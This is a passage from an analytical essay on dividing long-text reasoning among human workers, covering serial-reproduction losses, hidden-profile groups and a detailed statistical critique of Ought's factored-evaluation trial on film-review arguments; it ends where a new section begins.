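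The extractors missed the fact that one of the terrorists worked at the exchange. Li and colleagues believe the workers got the answer wrong because of this and other omissions. One voter chose New Jersey because the police had found C-4 there, which was a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know about the job. A margin of one vote is also weak evidence of how reliable the method is, since other voters might have picked the exchange even without that fact.

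The murder mystery was easier to divide because its facts are useful one at a time. Miss Scarlett had a knife, stood to inherit the victim's estate and visited his house that night. Each fact is about a named suspect and fits under means, motive or opportunity, so a worker can see that it matters without knowing the other two. In the terrorist plot, the facts are connected by phone numbers, addresses and false names, and a worker who sees only one fact can't tell which others it connects to. The terrorist plot also has more documents, but that alone would not have caused the failure, since more workers could have read them.

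The format in which workers passed on their findings also mattered. In the preliminary studies for *CrowdIA*, workers drew diagrams of people and places joined by lines. The next workers didn't know where to start reading the diagrams, and their theories omitted or contradicted the main findings. Li and colleagues replaced the diagrams with tagged sentences, which a stranger can understand without the writer's explanation.

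### Retelling and summarising in chains

In *Remembering* (1932), the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied how material changes as people retell it. He used repeated reproduction, in which the same person recalls the material several times, and serial reproduction, in which each person passes a version to the next, as in the game of telephone.

*Bartlett revisited* compares the two procedures directly, using lists of related words. The number of words people recalled stayed constant when the same person repeated the list, but fell markedly when the list passed from person to person. The loss therefore comes from the change of person, not the number of repetitions. Someone who studied the original list can remember on her third attempt a word she forgot on her second, but the next person in a chain has no way of knowing the word was there.

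Stories shrink quickly too. Breithaupt, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game*, wrote stories of 13 to 16 sentences in which a key event at the end resolves a person's problem. People read a story for at least 40 seconds and then retold it on a new screen that didn't show the original. The next person read the retelling and did the same. After three retellings, 23.5% of the details remained, and the texts were about 23% as long as the originals. The first reteller removed 55% of the length, and the next two together removed about half of what remained.

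The key event survived better than the average detail. It was intact in 50% of the final versions and partly preserved in another 19%, but it was missing completely from 31%, a high rate of loss for the event that resolves the story.

Breithaupt and colleagues also had other people rate how surprising each version was. Ratings of the originals and of the third retellings correlated strongly, at 0.69 to 0.93 across the three sets of stories. Among retellings that had lost the key event, the correlation was above 0.4 in two sets but only 0.15 in the third. Some retellers apparently remembered that the ending was astonishing but forgot what it was, and made up a suitable one. A combiner who reads an alarming note therefore can't assume that it still contains the fact that caused the alarm.

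The retellers in these experiments had to remember the text, shorten it and pass it on, so the losses from all three are mixed together. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019) removed the need to remember and separated the effects of shortening and relaying. Workers on a crowdsourcing platform shortened 16 abstracts of medical papers, each about 2,000 characters long, to 1,000 characters. Other workers shortened the results to 500 characters, and so on down to 250, 125 and 64, with eight chains for each abstract. Another group shortened the original abstracts directly to each of these lengths. Both groups' summaries were the same length, so any difference between them must come from the relaying.

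Relayed summaries fully preserved fewer facts than direct ones, with the largest drop for the main conclusion. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues report that, for a given length, relayed summaries stated the main conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often. The mix of fully preserved facts also differed. At 64 characters, details about who took part in the study made up 29% of these facts in relayed summaries and 14% in direct ones, while conclusions made up 4% in relayed summaries and 13% in direct ones.

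For example, one abstract reports that coffee drinkers were more likely to die during the study, but that after accounting for smoking and other factors, coffee was associated with a lower risk of death. In one chain, the summaries gradually lost this distinction, and the last one contradicted the paper. Unlike the number of participants, a conclusion often depends on a qualification, and a worker who never saw the qualification can't tell that the sentence she receives is misleading.

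Relaying was not always harmful. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that when a worker summarized the best of the previous step's eight summaries, the one that fully preserved the most facts, the result was generally as good as a summary written from the original abstract, or better. This is presumably because plain language is easier to condense than medical jargon. Even then, the main conclusion did not benefit. The researchers also picked the best summary by comparing it with the original, while a real scheme would need another method, such as the votes that workers in context trees cast for the most informative summary.

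Workers who did well on a quiz about the subject lost significantly fewer facts than other workers when summarising the original abstract, but not when summarising other people's summaries. If only a few workers know the subject, they should therefore be the ones who read the original text, with others doing the later steps.

Between summaries of similar quality, workers also lost less in the later steps when they were given one that kept more of the author's key phrases. This is a reason to pass on short quotations along with notes, as debaters did for their judges, because repeated paraphrasing can move far from the original meaning without anyone making an obvious mistake.

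In all of these chains, the recipient gets one message and can't ask about it. In jigsaw teaching, by contrast, each pupil in a group studies one part of a topic and then teaches it to the others, who can ask questions. A test that scores the parts separately can measure how much is lost in relaying by comparing each pupil's score on the part she read with her scores on the parts her classmates taught her. This would probably overstate the loss for a decomposition scheme, because a pupil spends longer on her own part and prepares to explain it.

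### Groups whose members know different things

Even if nobody distorts a message, a group can fail to use what its members know. Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced an experiment in which a group chooses between candidates and each member has only some of the facts. In a hidden profile, the facts together favour one candidate, but each member's share favours another.

In an invented example, three people are choosing between Anna, who has six strengths, and Ben, who has four. All three know Ben's four strengths, but knowledge of Anna's six is split among them, two each. Everyone starts out preferring Ben by four to two. If they pooled their facts, they would prefer Anna by six to four.

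Now suppose that each person has a 40% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. Each of Ben's strengths is known to all three people, so the chance that at least one of them mentions it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, compared with 40% for each of Anna's, which only one person knows. Most of the discussion is about things everybody already knew. At the end, each person knows her own two facts about Anna and an average of 1.6 of the other four, or 3.6 in total, and still prefers Ben. In this example, people would have to mention more than half of what they know for the group to prefer Anna.

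According to *Quality of group decisions by board members*, a meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues (2012) found that groups often fail to share the specialist information each member has, and tend to stick with the option most members preferred before the discussion. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) distinguishes bias in what people discuss from bias in how they process it. For example, someone who already prefers Ben may hear about Anna's strengths but give them too little weight.

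To find out how much of the failure the discussion caused, an experimenter needs to know how well the members would have done without it. *Process gains in group decision making* estimates this from the average quality of the members' decisions before they talk. The same comparison would be useful for decomposition schemes. If a combiner who reads ten sets of notes does no better than the average of ten separate guesses, the notes are not helping.

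In hidden-profile groups, unlike Li and colleagues' crowds, members talk to each other and each forms an opinion about the final answer. Workers who only extract facts don't need an opinion, which protects a scheme from the second problem. The protection disappears if the combiner asks subworkers for their answers instead of their evidence. In the example, all three people would vote for Ben, and the combiner would have no sign that anything was wrong. Three lists of strengths would show that Anna is the better candidate, provided that each person wrote down everything she knew, including facts that didn't seem to matter.

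## Judges who each check one step of an argument

A group whose members list their facts can still reach a wrong answer if they leave out facts that seem irrelevant. To avoid this, someone who has read the whole text could pick out the relevant facts and write a complete argument for an answer. Each subworker would then only have to check one step of the argument, as in factored evaluation.

The person who wrote the argument may be mistaken or dishonest, so the scheme works only if people can recognise a bad step when they see it on its own. Ought first ran several trials in which participants had more freedom and rarely finished, then tested whether people could recognise bad steps in this way.

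### From open questions to finished arguments

In its early trials, Ought left participants to work out how to divide a problem. Alongside the SAT sessions of 2018, it ran a series called Relay, in which people took ten-minute turns at a mathematical programming puzzle, each leaving notes for the next person. Ninety-eight people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles. They solved four of the puzzles. Not all of the participants could have solved such puzzles alone, so it is hard to say how much of the failure came from dividing the work. People also needed several turns to learn that tidying the notes for the next person could help more than continuing to work on the puzzle.

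When Ought moved on to judging answers, it illustrated the method with Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from wood pulp and ice. Two experts read an article about the plan and give opposite answers on whether it could have worked. A judge who has not read the article asks for the best argument for the first answer, and then how strong that argument is. A second judge sees only the question about strength and the experts' answers to it. She chooses between those answers, and can first ask more questions, which go to other judges. The process stops when a judge can choose without asking anything.

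The trial with music reviews worked this way, and each judge could ask up to six questions. Since every question went to a new judge who could also ask six, three levels could produce 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 subquestions. No tree of questions grew that large, but one still had no answer after more than two months, 42 subquestions and 195 assignments worked on by 22 people. Ought then introduced a variant called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree to pursue one line of questions and concede the rest.

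Ought had hoped that participants would develop good strategies as they tried to win. They did develop some tactics, but many were specific to the game's rules and to questions about album reviews. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a text, so Ought began to explore giving several people the same task and having them vote. By October 2019, it had not shown that the method worked reliably.

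One strategy from this period was to have the experts write out a complete argument for each answer at the start. The number of steps to check would then be known in advance, and nobody would have to think of good questions. Ought used such arguments in its next trial, which it reported in January 2020.

### A claim, its reasons and its quotations

In this trial, an expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. Either way, the expert argued for it with subclaims, each supported by quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttals, which were quotations meant to undermine each step, for example by showing that a supporting quotation was out of context.

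Ought calls such an argument a claim tree. It made three versions of the tree for each of 51 claims about 51 reviews.

| Version | What it contains | What each judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | The main claim | The main claim |
| Depth 1 | The main claim, with quotations for and against it | All of this |
| Depth 2 | The main claim, subclaims, quotations for each subclaim, and rebuttals | The main claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, or one subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals |

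In a depth-2 tree, the judges of the top step say how likely the main claim is to be true if all the subclaims are true. Each of the other judges says how likely one subclaim is to be true, given the quotations. All the judges answer with a percentage and explain it, and none of them sees the review. A tree with three subclaims has four steps, and trees in the trial had an average of 4.2 steps.

The combiner is a fixed rule that accepts the main claim if every step passes and rejects it otherwise. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024), a later benchmark for programs that check reasoning, also counts a chain of reasoning as correct only if every step is correct. If a step in the benchmark combines outside facts with reasoning, the reasoning is labeled on the assumption that the facts are well supported, much as Ought's judges of the top step assumed that the subclaims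 were true.

At least four people judged each step, and they often disagreed, so Ought used two settings to decide whether the step had passed. The percentile determined which judgment counted, from the most sceptical (near 0) to the most trusting (near 100). The threshold was the value that judgment had to exceed for the step to pass.

In an invented example, four judges rate a step at 20%, 64%, 70% and 90%. The 1st percentile of these ratings is about 21%, the 25th is 53%, and the median is 67%. Ought tried three settings on its data. The step would pass under the setting that requires the 25th percentile to exceed 50%. It would fail under the other two, which require the 1st percentile to exceed 23% and the median to exceed 75%, respectively.

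### Accuracy at each depth

Ought collected 2,722 judgments: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2. Each claim at depth 0 received about 17 judgments, and each step at the other depths received 7 or 8. Because Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, it looked for the settings at each depth that gave the highest recall (the share of true claims accepted) while keeping precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) above 80%.

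| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| True claims rejected | 23 | 16 | 14 |
| False claims accepted | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| False claims rejected | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Total claims | 51 | 51 | 49 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

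The totals differ because two of the depth-2 trees had a step with fewer than four judgments. Ought says it restricted the analysis to the other 49 trees, but its counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51.

The depth-0 column shows results for people who saw only the claim. They could not tell true claims from false ones, and gave both a median rating of 50%. Ought could still find settings that gave perfect precision and an accuracy slightly above one half, by accepting two claims that both happened to be true. The choice of settings presumably explains some of the success at depths 1 and 2 as well.

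The rule was right about 34 of 49 claims (69%) at depth 2 and 33 of 51 (65%) at depth 1. Ought says its results do not show whether the two depths differ.

Accuracy at depth 2 falls quickly when the settings change. The first row of the next table repeats the result above. For the other three rows, Ought reports precision, recall and accuracy, from which the counts can be calculated.

| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Accuracy |
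|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 10 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.55 |

Rejecting every claim would give the correct answer on 25 of the 49, or 51%. The highest possible score is 100%, because the experts' opinions are the answer key. The four settings recover 38%, 33%, 17% and 8% of the gap between these two scores.

If Ought had fixed the first setting in advance, the result would be fairly strong evidence that the judges could tell good arguments from bad ones. Chance alone would produce such an uneven split only about twice in a thousand trials. For the third setting, the figure is about one in six. But Ought chose its settings after seeing the data. It had set a threshold beforehand, based on earlier work, but decided that the earlier set-up was too different to be a useful comparison. The estimate of accuracy on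 new claims should therefore be below 0.69, though the trial can't show how far below.

The judges did notice some bad steps. By the 25th percentile of the ratings, nine of the 25 false claims had a step rated below 25%, but only one of the 24 true claims did. If a combiner rejected only those ten claims, it would be right about nine, but it would accept the other 16 false claims. People who check single steps may be better at flagging some bad arguments than at confirming good ones. This cut-off also came from looking at the data, so a new trial would have to test it.

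Judges tended to be too trusting. The average rating was above 50% for most steps, even when the expert considered the claim false. No false claim seemed obviously false to every judge, though some true claims seemed obviously true to all of them. This helps explain why the 1st percentile worked best, since the most sceptical judge made up for the others being too trusting.

### What each extra step costs

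Even competent judges will reject many sound arguments under the weakest-step rule. Suppose a sound step passes with probability s, and the steps pass or fail independently. A sound tree with n steps then passes with probability

sⁿ

If judges pass 90% of sound steps (s = 0.9), a sound tree with the average 4.2 steps passes about 64% of the time. To accept 90% of sound trees of that size, the judges would have to pass about 97.5% of sound steps. In the trial, the best setting accepted 42% of the true claims, which corresponds to an s of about 0.81.

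Using the 1st percentile makes this worse. With seven or eight judgments per step, the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest judgment, so a single rating below about 23% can make the whole argument fail. The average tree had 32 judgments. If each judge has a 3% chance of rating a sound step that low, all 32 judgments clear the threshold only 38% of the time, close to the 42% that Ought observed.

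Under this setting, adding judges makes acceptance less likely, although it would normally make a result more reliable. With the same 3% chance, a sound step passes 89% of the time if four people judge it and 69% of the time if twelve do. Ought did not keep the number of judges per step constant, so some arguments faced a harder test than others for reasons unrelated to their quality.

Mistakes about sound steps can also make the judges look better at finding errors than they are. Suppose a false claim rests on one bad step, which the judges catch 60% of the time, and 3.2 sound ones that each pass 90% of the time. The rule then rejects the claim about 71% of the time, but 11 of those 71 percentage points come from cases where the judges missed the bad step and doubted a sound one. Ought's accuracy figures count a false claim as correctly rejected whichever step the judges doubted.

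The rule also treats every subclaim as essential. This is right for a proof, where one false premise ruins the conclusion, but an argument about a film review may consist of several separate reasons. A reader might cite a critic's praise for the acting, the script and the music as evidence that he liked the film. If she is wrong about the music, the other two reasons still support her conclusion, but the rule would reject it.

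Ought hopes to use much deeper trees and suggests that a depth-5 tree should settle a larger set of claims than a depth-2 tree. If each claim rests on 3.2 subclaims, as in the trial, a depth-5 tree has

1 + 3.2 + 3.2² + 3.2³ + 3.2⁴ ≈ 152 steps

With s at 0.9, almost no sound tree of that size would pass. For such a tree to pass as often as a 4.2-step tree does, judges would have to pass 99.7% of sound steps. They might manage that if the steps in deeper trees were much simpler, and the purpose of dividing the argument further is to make the steps simpler.

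The Most Interesting Branch variant may offer another solution. If an opponent has to pick one line of attack from the main claim down to a quotation, a depth-5 tree needs only five checks. If judges get each check right 90% of the time, a sound argument passes all five 59% of the time. But the result then depends on the opponent finding the weakest line, and in the debates about stories, skilled debaters often missed the passage that would have won them the debate.

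### Rich kids and slumming brats

Ought examined the mistakes under the third setting in the table, the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims that the rule accepted, although its precision figure implies eight.

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two accurate quotations from the review, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these words can reasonably picture teenagers, but the reviewer was calling adults in their twenties immature.

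The rebuttal had to be a quotation of at most 200 characters from a review that could be up to 5,000 characters long. Several remarks in the review suggest that the group is older, including one that a member has graduated from college. But one member's graduation doesn't prove that the others have left school, and the other hints are spread across the review.

Ought describes quotations of this kind as making the false claim more than 60% likely when read alone, but less than 10% likely when read with the whole review. The odds have to fall from 3 to 2 in favour of the claim to 9 to 1 against it, a factor of 13.5. Suppose the review contains several independent hints, each of which halves the odds. One hint would lower the probability from 60% to 43%, two would lower it to 27%, and four would lower it below 10%. A rebuttal with room for only one hint would therefore leave the judge unsure,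 even though the full review shows that the claim is very probably false.

Ought found that a quotation of about 300 characters would have been enough for some claims, so a slightly higher limit on quotation length would have helped with those, but not with claims whose context ran through the whole review. A judge who sees a whole debate can at least ask for the text around a quotation, but Ought's step judges had to rate what they were given.

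Film reviews are easy to misuse in this way. Columbia Journalism Review's *Misquoted* (2019) collected praise quoted in film advertisements that the critics almost certainly did not intend. Some of it came from an Ebert review. The shorter a passage is, the more its meaning depends on what surrounds it (The Fallacy Files, *Quoting Out of Context*), which is a general reason to worry about a 200-character limit.

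Ought could have required the experts to use only quotations that make sense alone, but somebody would have to decide which ones do. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) discusses the same difficulty for claims that fact-checkers take from a longer text. In one of its examples, a claim about John's comments should have mentioned that he made them in a podcast episode about electric vehicles. People's judgments of whether a claim has enough context are often subjective and hard to make consistent, so the paper proposes measuring whether missing context changes the fact-checker's verdict. A similar test would work for quotations: one group of judges could rate a subclaim from the quotation alone, and another from the quotation with its surrounding paragraph. If their ratings differ widely, the quotation is unsafe to use alone.

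Evidence can be accurate but misleading outside reviews too. In *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, Dunn (2024) wrote procedures for checking single factual claims, based partly on guides for fact-checkers and librarians, and then tried to defeat them. The strictest procedure required several reputable sources, plus one the checker had to find herself. It still accepted the claim that scientists have conclusively shown that precognition, or paranormal knowledge of the future, exists. The supporting sources included an encyclopedia entry, a news article and two books by academics. Dunn ran these tests alone and deliberately looked for failures, so they don't show how often ordinary checkers would be fooled. But they suggest that the lowest steps of an argument, where a claim is checked against its evidence, aren't always the easiest to judge.

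### A gap that no quotation could show

Another false claim concerned a film banned in China. According to the claim, the reviewer was glad that the film's political statement had spread around the world in spite of the ban. The expert gave four subclaims:

- The reviewer emphasises what the film has to say politically about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
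- The reviewer describes the film's politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The reviewer was pleased that people could see the film's artistic treatment of history. Together, these seem to support the claim, but none of them shows that he was glad about the spread of the political statement in particular.

The second expert could not expose this gap because Ought allowed only quotations as rebuttals. She needed to point out that the subclaims show excitement about the film but not about its politics. She could quote no sentence from the review to show this, because a reviewer has no reason to list opinions he doesn't hold.

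The judges of this step had the main claim and all four subclaims in front of them, and only had to decide whether the main claim followed from the subclaims. Seeing more of the review might have corrected them, but they could also have found the flaw by reading the claims carefully. Their failure is therefore more worrying for factored evaluation than that of the judges of the activists' ages, who lacked text that would have changed their minds. Factored evaluation assumes that a step is easy to judge once it is small enough.

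This was also the more common kind of error. Ought lists failure to notice missing evidence as an important cause of eight of its nine false positives. It also lists the complexity of single steps as an important cause of eight. Ambiguous or figurative language contributed to three. In another three the claim was not clearly false, and in two the rebuttals were badly chosen. Several trees had more than one of these problems.

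Judges may have trouble noticing missing evidence because they compare each subclaim with the main claim and find it relevant, as all four subclaims about the Chinese film are. A judge would be more likely to see the gap if she first wrote down what must be true for the claim to follow, then looked for it among the subclaims. Ought suggests better instructions and training for this problem but did not test either.

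### True claims that don't fit into quotations

At the same setting, the rule rejected 12 true claims. For six of them, Ought found that the evidence in the review was too ambiguous or indirect to support a convincing case in a small tree.

One film review describes the life of Ruth, who looks after an old racist in a nursing home, gets stuck behind a truck spewing black smoke, and has the plot of her new book spoiled by a man she thought was nice. No single sentence reveals much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good. If an expert claims that the reviewer likes the film and quotes the truck or the spoiled book as evidence, a judge will see only an annoying incident. The same happens when a critic shows that a film is original by describing its scenes for two paragraphs without using the word "original".

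Similarly, summaries of novels can lose a theme that builds up through small details. Quotations preserve the original wording, but this does not help if the meaning comes from many details together. The expert could state the overall impression as a subclaim, but the quotations needed to support it would be just as weak.

The experts also made mistakes, which contributed substantially to eight of the 12 rejections. Some of the main claims were open to dispute, and some trees contained vague claims or subclaims that were more specific than the argument needed. Under the weakest-step rule, judges who rightly reject an overly specific subclaim can cause the whole argument to be rejected, even though a more modest subclaim would have supported the conclusion equally well.

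### The remedies, and a missing comparison

Ought concluded that factored evaluation can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones but is brittle in its current form, even for arguments with one to five steps. It expected more varied kinds of evidence, larger trees and different instructions to improve the results. Each of these changes addresses a failure in the trial, but they also create problems for one another.

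If the second expert could write rebuttals, she could point out that nothing in the subclaims shows pleasure at the spread of the film's politics. But she tries to undermine true claims as well as false ones, and writing would help her do both. Ought would let each rebuttal be a claim with its own quotations and rebuttal, which would help keep her honest but would add steps. In the studies that gave readers quotations from both sides, adding written arguments did not make the readers more accurate. Those readers could look at the story themselves, though, so they needed an explanation less than Ought's judges did.

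Larger trees would let an expert build an indirect case from smaller points. They would also give judges more chances to reject a sound step, unless the steps became much easier or Ought changed the rule for combining them. Better instructions don't have this drawback. The disagreement between judges suggests that many were unsure what to do, and Ought considered starting again with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

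Ought lists the flaws of the trial at length. Three of them probably favoured depth 2 over depth 1:

- The experts, who were Ought employees and knew the purpose of the trial, had instructions to choose claims that depth-2 trees would support best.
- Judges of the top step in a depth-2 tree could see up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, while depth-1 judges saw 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 of rebuttals. Some of the additional characters were standard wording that carried no information.
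- Many participants judged several steps of the same depth-2 tree, so they may have remembered context that they were not supposed to have. Ought tried to avoid assigning people to the same tree twice, asked them whether they had seen other steps, and excluded their judgments if they said it had affected them. A depth-1 tree has only one step, so this could not happen there.

Depth 2 had these advantages and still did not clearly beat depth 1, so the trial does not support the idea that splitting an argument into more steps makes it easier to judge.

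Other flaws affect both depths. Ought changed the judges' instructions slightly while collecting data. The same expert wrote each claim and the argument for it, and she may have argued less well for claims she knew were false. If so, the judges may have been responding to badly made arguments, which a more skilful deceiver would avoid. The claims also stayed close to the text, because a small tree can't support a long inference.

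The trial also lacked a group of judges who saw a whole depth-2 tree at once, though such a tree takes only a minute or two to read. If these judges had also accepted the claim about the Chinese film, the fault would lie with the argument or the restriction to quotations. If they had rejected it, the fault would lie with showing each judge a single step. Without this comparison, it is unknown how much dividing the argument among judges reduced accuracy.

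The reviews were also short, at about 5,000 characters, or roughly 850 words. Reading one takes about four minutes, while checking a depth-2 tree took an average of 32 separate judgments on top of two experts' work. This is acceptable in a test, because people must read the whole text to supply the answer key. But results on reviews this short can't show how well the method would work on a book, where the context that corrects a quotation may be hundreds of pages away.

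### No second trial

Evans (2020) announced the results on the online forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, where he again reported modest success and warned that the method was brittle. Wei Dai later commented that the results did not seem very conclusive. He had found no sign of the further experiments Ought had talked about, and asked what had happened and what it implied for schemes of this kind. His comment has no reply on the page.

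Ought later wrote that it had ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, before the report came out, and had since built Elicit, at first a tool for forecasters. Ought did not assess factored evaluation in that announcement. Its project page lists no human trial after the film reviews. In August 2022, someone asked Ought whether anyone was still researching factored cognition. Ought replied that it was not sure whether anyone outside Elicit was, but it named several researchers who were interested.

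Nobody appears to have repeated Ought's trial with people since. Later experiments with human judges have mainly studied debate, including *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which has 507 human decisions. Repeating Ought's trial would cost less than most of these studies because Ought published all its trees, judgments and explanations. New judges could rate the same steps under settings fixed in advance, and others could rate the whole trees.

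## Whether these results apply to human subworkers

The judges in the film-review trial that Ought (2020) ran worked much as subworkers would, but most participants in the other experiments did not. Someone who skims a story for 40 seconds has a different job from someone who takes notes on one chunk for a stranger. An inference from these experiments to decomposition schemes for long texts rests on five premises:

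1. The participants faced the limit that a subworker would face.
2. The questions needed evidence from several places in the text.
3. When participants failed, the limit was the cause, and not low pay, confusing wording or lack of practice.
4. Small trees and short chains predict what large ones would do.
5. Findings about people hold for other workers in the same role.

The fifth premise matters only if some of the workers are programs.

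### Whether participants faced a subworker's limit

Readers with timed access can look anywhere in the text but have little time to think, while a subworker can study her chunk for as long as she likes but can't see the rest. Subworkers could therefore do better or worse than the results for timed readers suggest.

Suppose an answer depends on n passages. A timed reader finds each one with probability f. A subworker whose chunk contains one realises that it matters and writes it down with probability r. If the passages are independent, the chance that all of them reach the person who answers is fⁿ for the timed reader and rⁿ for the scheme. With n = 2, f = 0.6 and r = 0.8, the chance is 36% for the timed reader and 64% for the scheme. If r is 0.3 instead, the scheme's chance is 9%.

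Whether r is higher than f depends on the passage. A subworker with time to read will almost certainly notice a confession of murder. But the workers in Li and colleagues' study ignored facts about aliases, which a reader who knew the false name could have found with one search. None of the experiments measured both f and r for the same text.

In the debates run by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. This brings those judges closer to a subworker's situation, but they had help that many schemes can't provide, because the debaters chose quotations after reading the whole story. Nobody can do that if the text is so long that nobody has read it all. The design makes sense for debaters who stand in for AI systems that could read everything, but it gives judges too much help to represent a scheme made up only of people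 with one chunk each.

The premise can be useful even if it is not quite true, as long as the direction of the error is known. Debaters know which passages matter, so a combiner who depends on subworkers' choices is probably no more accurate than the debaters' judges. Accuracy under timed access gives neither an upper nor a lower limit for the combiner.

### Whether the questions needed several places

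If one passage is enough to answer a question, the subworker who has it can answer alone, and we learn little from the experiment about combining information from different passages. This may be true of many questions. In Pang and colleagues' study, people who read the full article thought most of the QuALITY questions needed less than a third of it.

However, that rating measures only how much text is needed, not where it is. Two short paragraphs at opposite ends of a story are far less than a third of it, but they would go to different people if the story were divided. If two needed passages lie at random places in a text of ten equal chunks, they fall into different chunks about 90% of the time. Even a single 150-word passage will be split 30% of the time if a program cuts the text every 500 words. Overlapping chunks solve this second problem, but they don't bring distant passages together.

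In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell list criteria for a good debate task. One is that a full proof of the answer must be longer than the debate allows, since otherwise one debater could write it out. The equivalent for a decomposition scheme is that no single chunk should settle the question. An experimenter could check this directly by giving people each chunk on its own and discarding the questions they can then answer. Pang and colleagues asked readers for an estimate instead.

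The table compares the main studies with these two premises.

| Study | Did participants face a subworker's limit? | Did the task need several places? |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | No | Unknown |
| Pang and colleagues | No | Sometimes |
| Bai and colleagues | No | Sometimes |
| Duggan and Payne | In part | Unknown |
| Parrish and colleagues | In part | Sometimes |
| Michael and colleagues | In part | Sometimes |
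| Khan and colleagues | In part | Sometimes |
| Breithaupt and colleagues | In part | No |
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Ought | Yes | Sometimes |
| Verroios and Bernstein | Yes | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes |

Verroios and Bernstein's workers built context trees to rate scenes, and Wu and colleagues' workers trained a model to summarise. Only Li and colleagues had people work towards the answer to a question. They used a handful of mysteries, and in the hardest of them nobody tried to answer after reading all the reports, or by guessing without them. So the studies that best match a real scheme have the least information about the floor (guessing without the text) and the ceiling (reading all of it).

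### Whether the limit caused the failures

People who earn little for a difficult and unfamiliar task may not try hard, and some will misunderstand it. Ought's judges may have disagreed because some of them misunderstood the task. If so, the experiments underestimate what well-paid and practised subworkers could achieve.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) varied the pay in two studies of people who judged a language model's answers. The questions each had two options and covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language). Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

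In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, first by guessing and then again after questioning the model freely. Half also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have reached by accepting every answer the model gave when asked directly. People who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%. That difference was not significant, but in an exploratory analysis the arguments helped when the model was wrong.

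Half of the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus, and knowing this made no significant difference. This is weak evidence about pay, because the bonus did not depend on their own answers. Recchia and colleagues would pay it if imitating the participant's way of asking questions made the same model at least ten percentage points more accurate on other questions. Nobody earned it, though one participant missed it by 0.1 percentage points.

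The second study had 106 freelancers answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they saw the model's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also had a list of points to check, written by the model. The half with the list scored 73%, and the other half scored 74%.

The first 67 freelancers received $17.50 per question. The other 39 received about the same, plus $15 for every correct answer. The two groups were about equally accurate, which makes it less likely that low pay explains the errors. But low pay can't be ruled out, because Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to the pay schemes at random, and they changed the instructions at the same time as the pay.

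The bonus also failed to prevent confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Each true detail they found in the explanation may have seemed to support the conclusion. A subworker who knows the combiner's provisional answer could make the same mistake while searching her chunk. It is probably safer to give her only the question, or the two leading answers without saying which is ahead.

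Seeing the same answer also makes people's errors more alike, so a vote among them can't correct many of those errors. Another ten people, who did the research without the model's help, also averaged 73%, but their scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 points for the people who saw the model's answers and had no list. With 48 questions, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points if everyone were equally able. So the people who worked alone probably differed in skill, while the others scored more alike than people answering independently would, presumably because they accepted most of the same answers.

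None of these studies involved a hidden text. Participants in the second study could search the whole web, so their errors show that people can misjudge an answer even when they have access to the evidence. The study didn't measure how much worse people do without that access.

There is even less evidence on training. Irving and Askell regarded its effect as an open question, but pointed to forecasting, where brief training in probability improved people's forecasts for one to two years. The experiments with hidden texts did not compare trained with untrained judges. Researchers chose their judges and let them practise, as Khan and colleagues did for five weeks. Pang and colleagues' hurried workers improved from round to round, though not necessarily because of practice.

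Choosing people with a general reasoning test may not help much either. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, the correlation between numeracy and accuracy was 0.25, so numeracy accounted for about 6% of the variance in accuracy. For a test of logical deduction, the correlation was 0.15, so scores accounted for about 2%.

An experimenter can compare subworkers with full readers from the same pool who get the same instructions, pay and practice. This doesn't require measuring the separate effects of wording, pay and practice. If the full readers do well, confusing wording and a general lack of effort can't explain why the subworkers do badly. Pang and colleagues' careful readers did well, which provides part of this comparison, though they worked under a different pay scheme. Practice might still help subworkers more than it helps full readers, which only a comparison of trained and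 untrained subworkers could show.

### Whether small trees predict large ones

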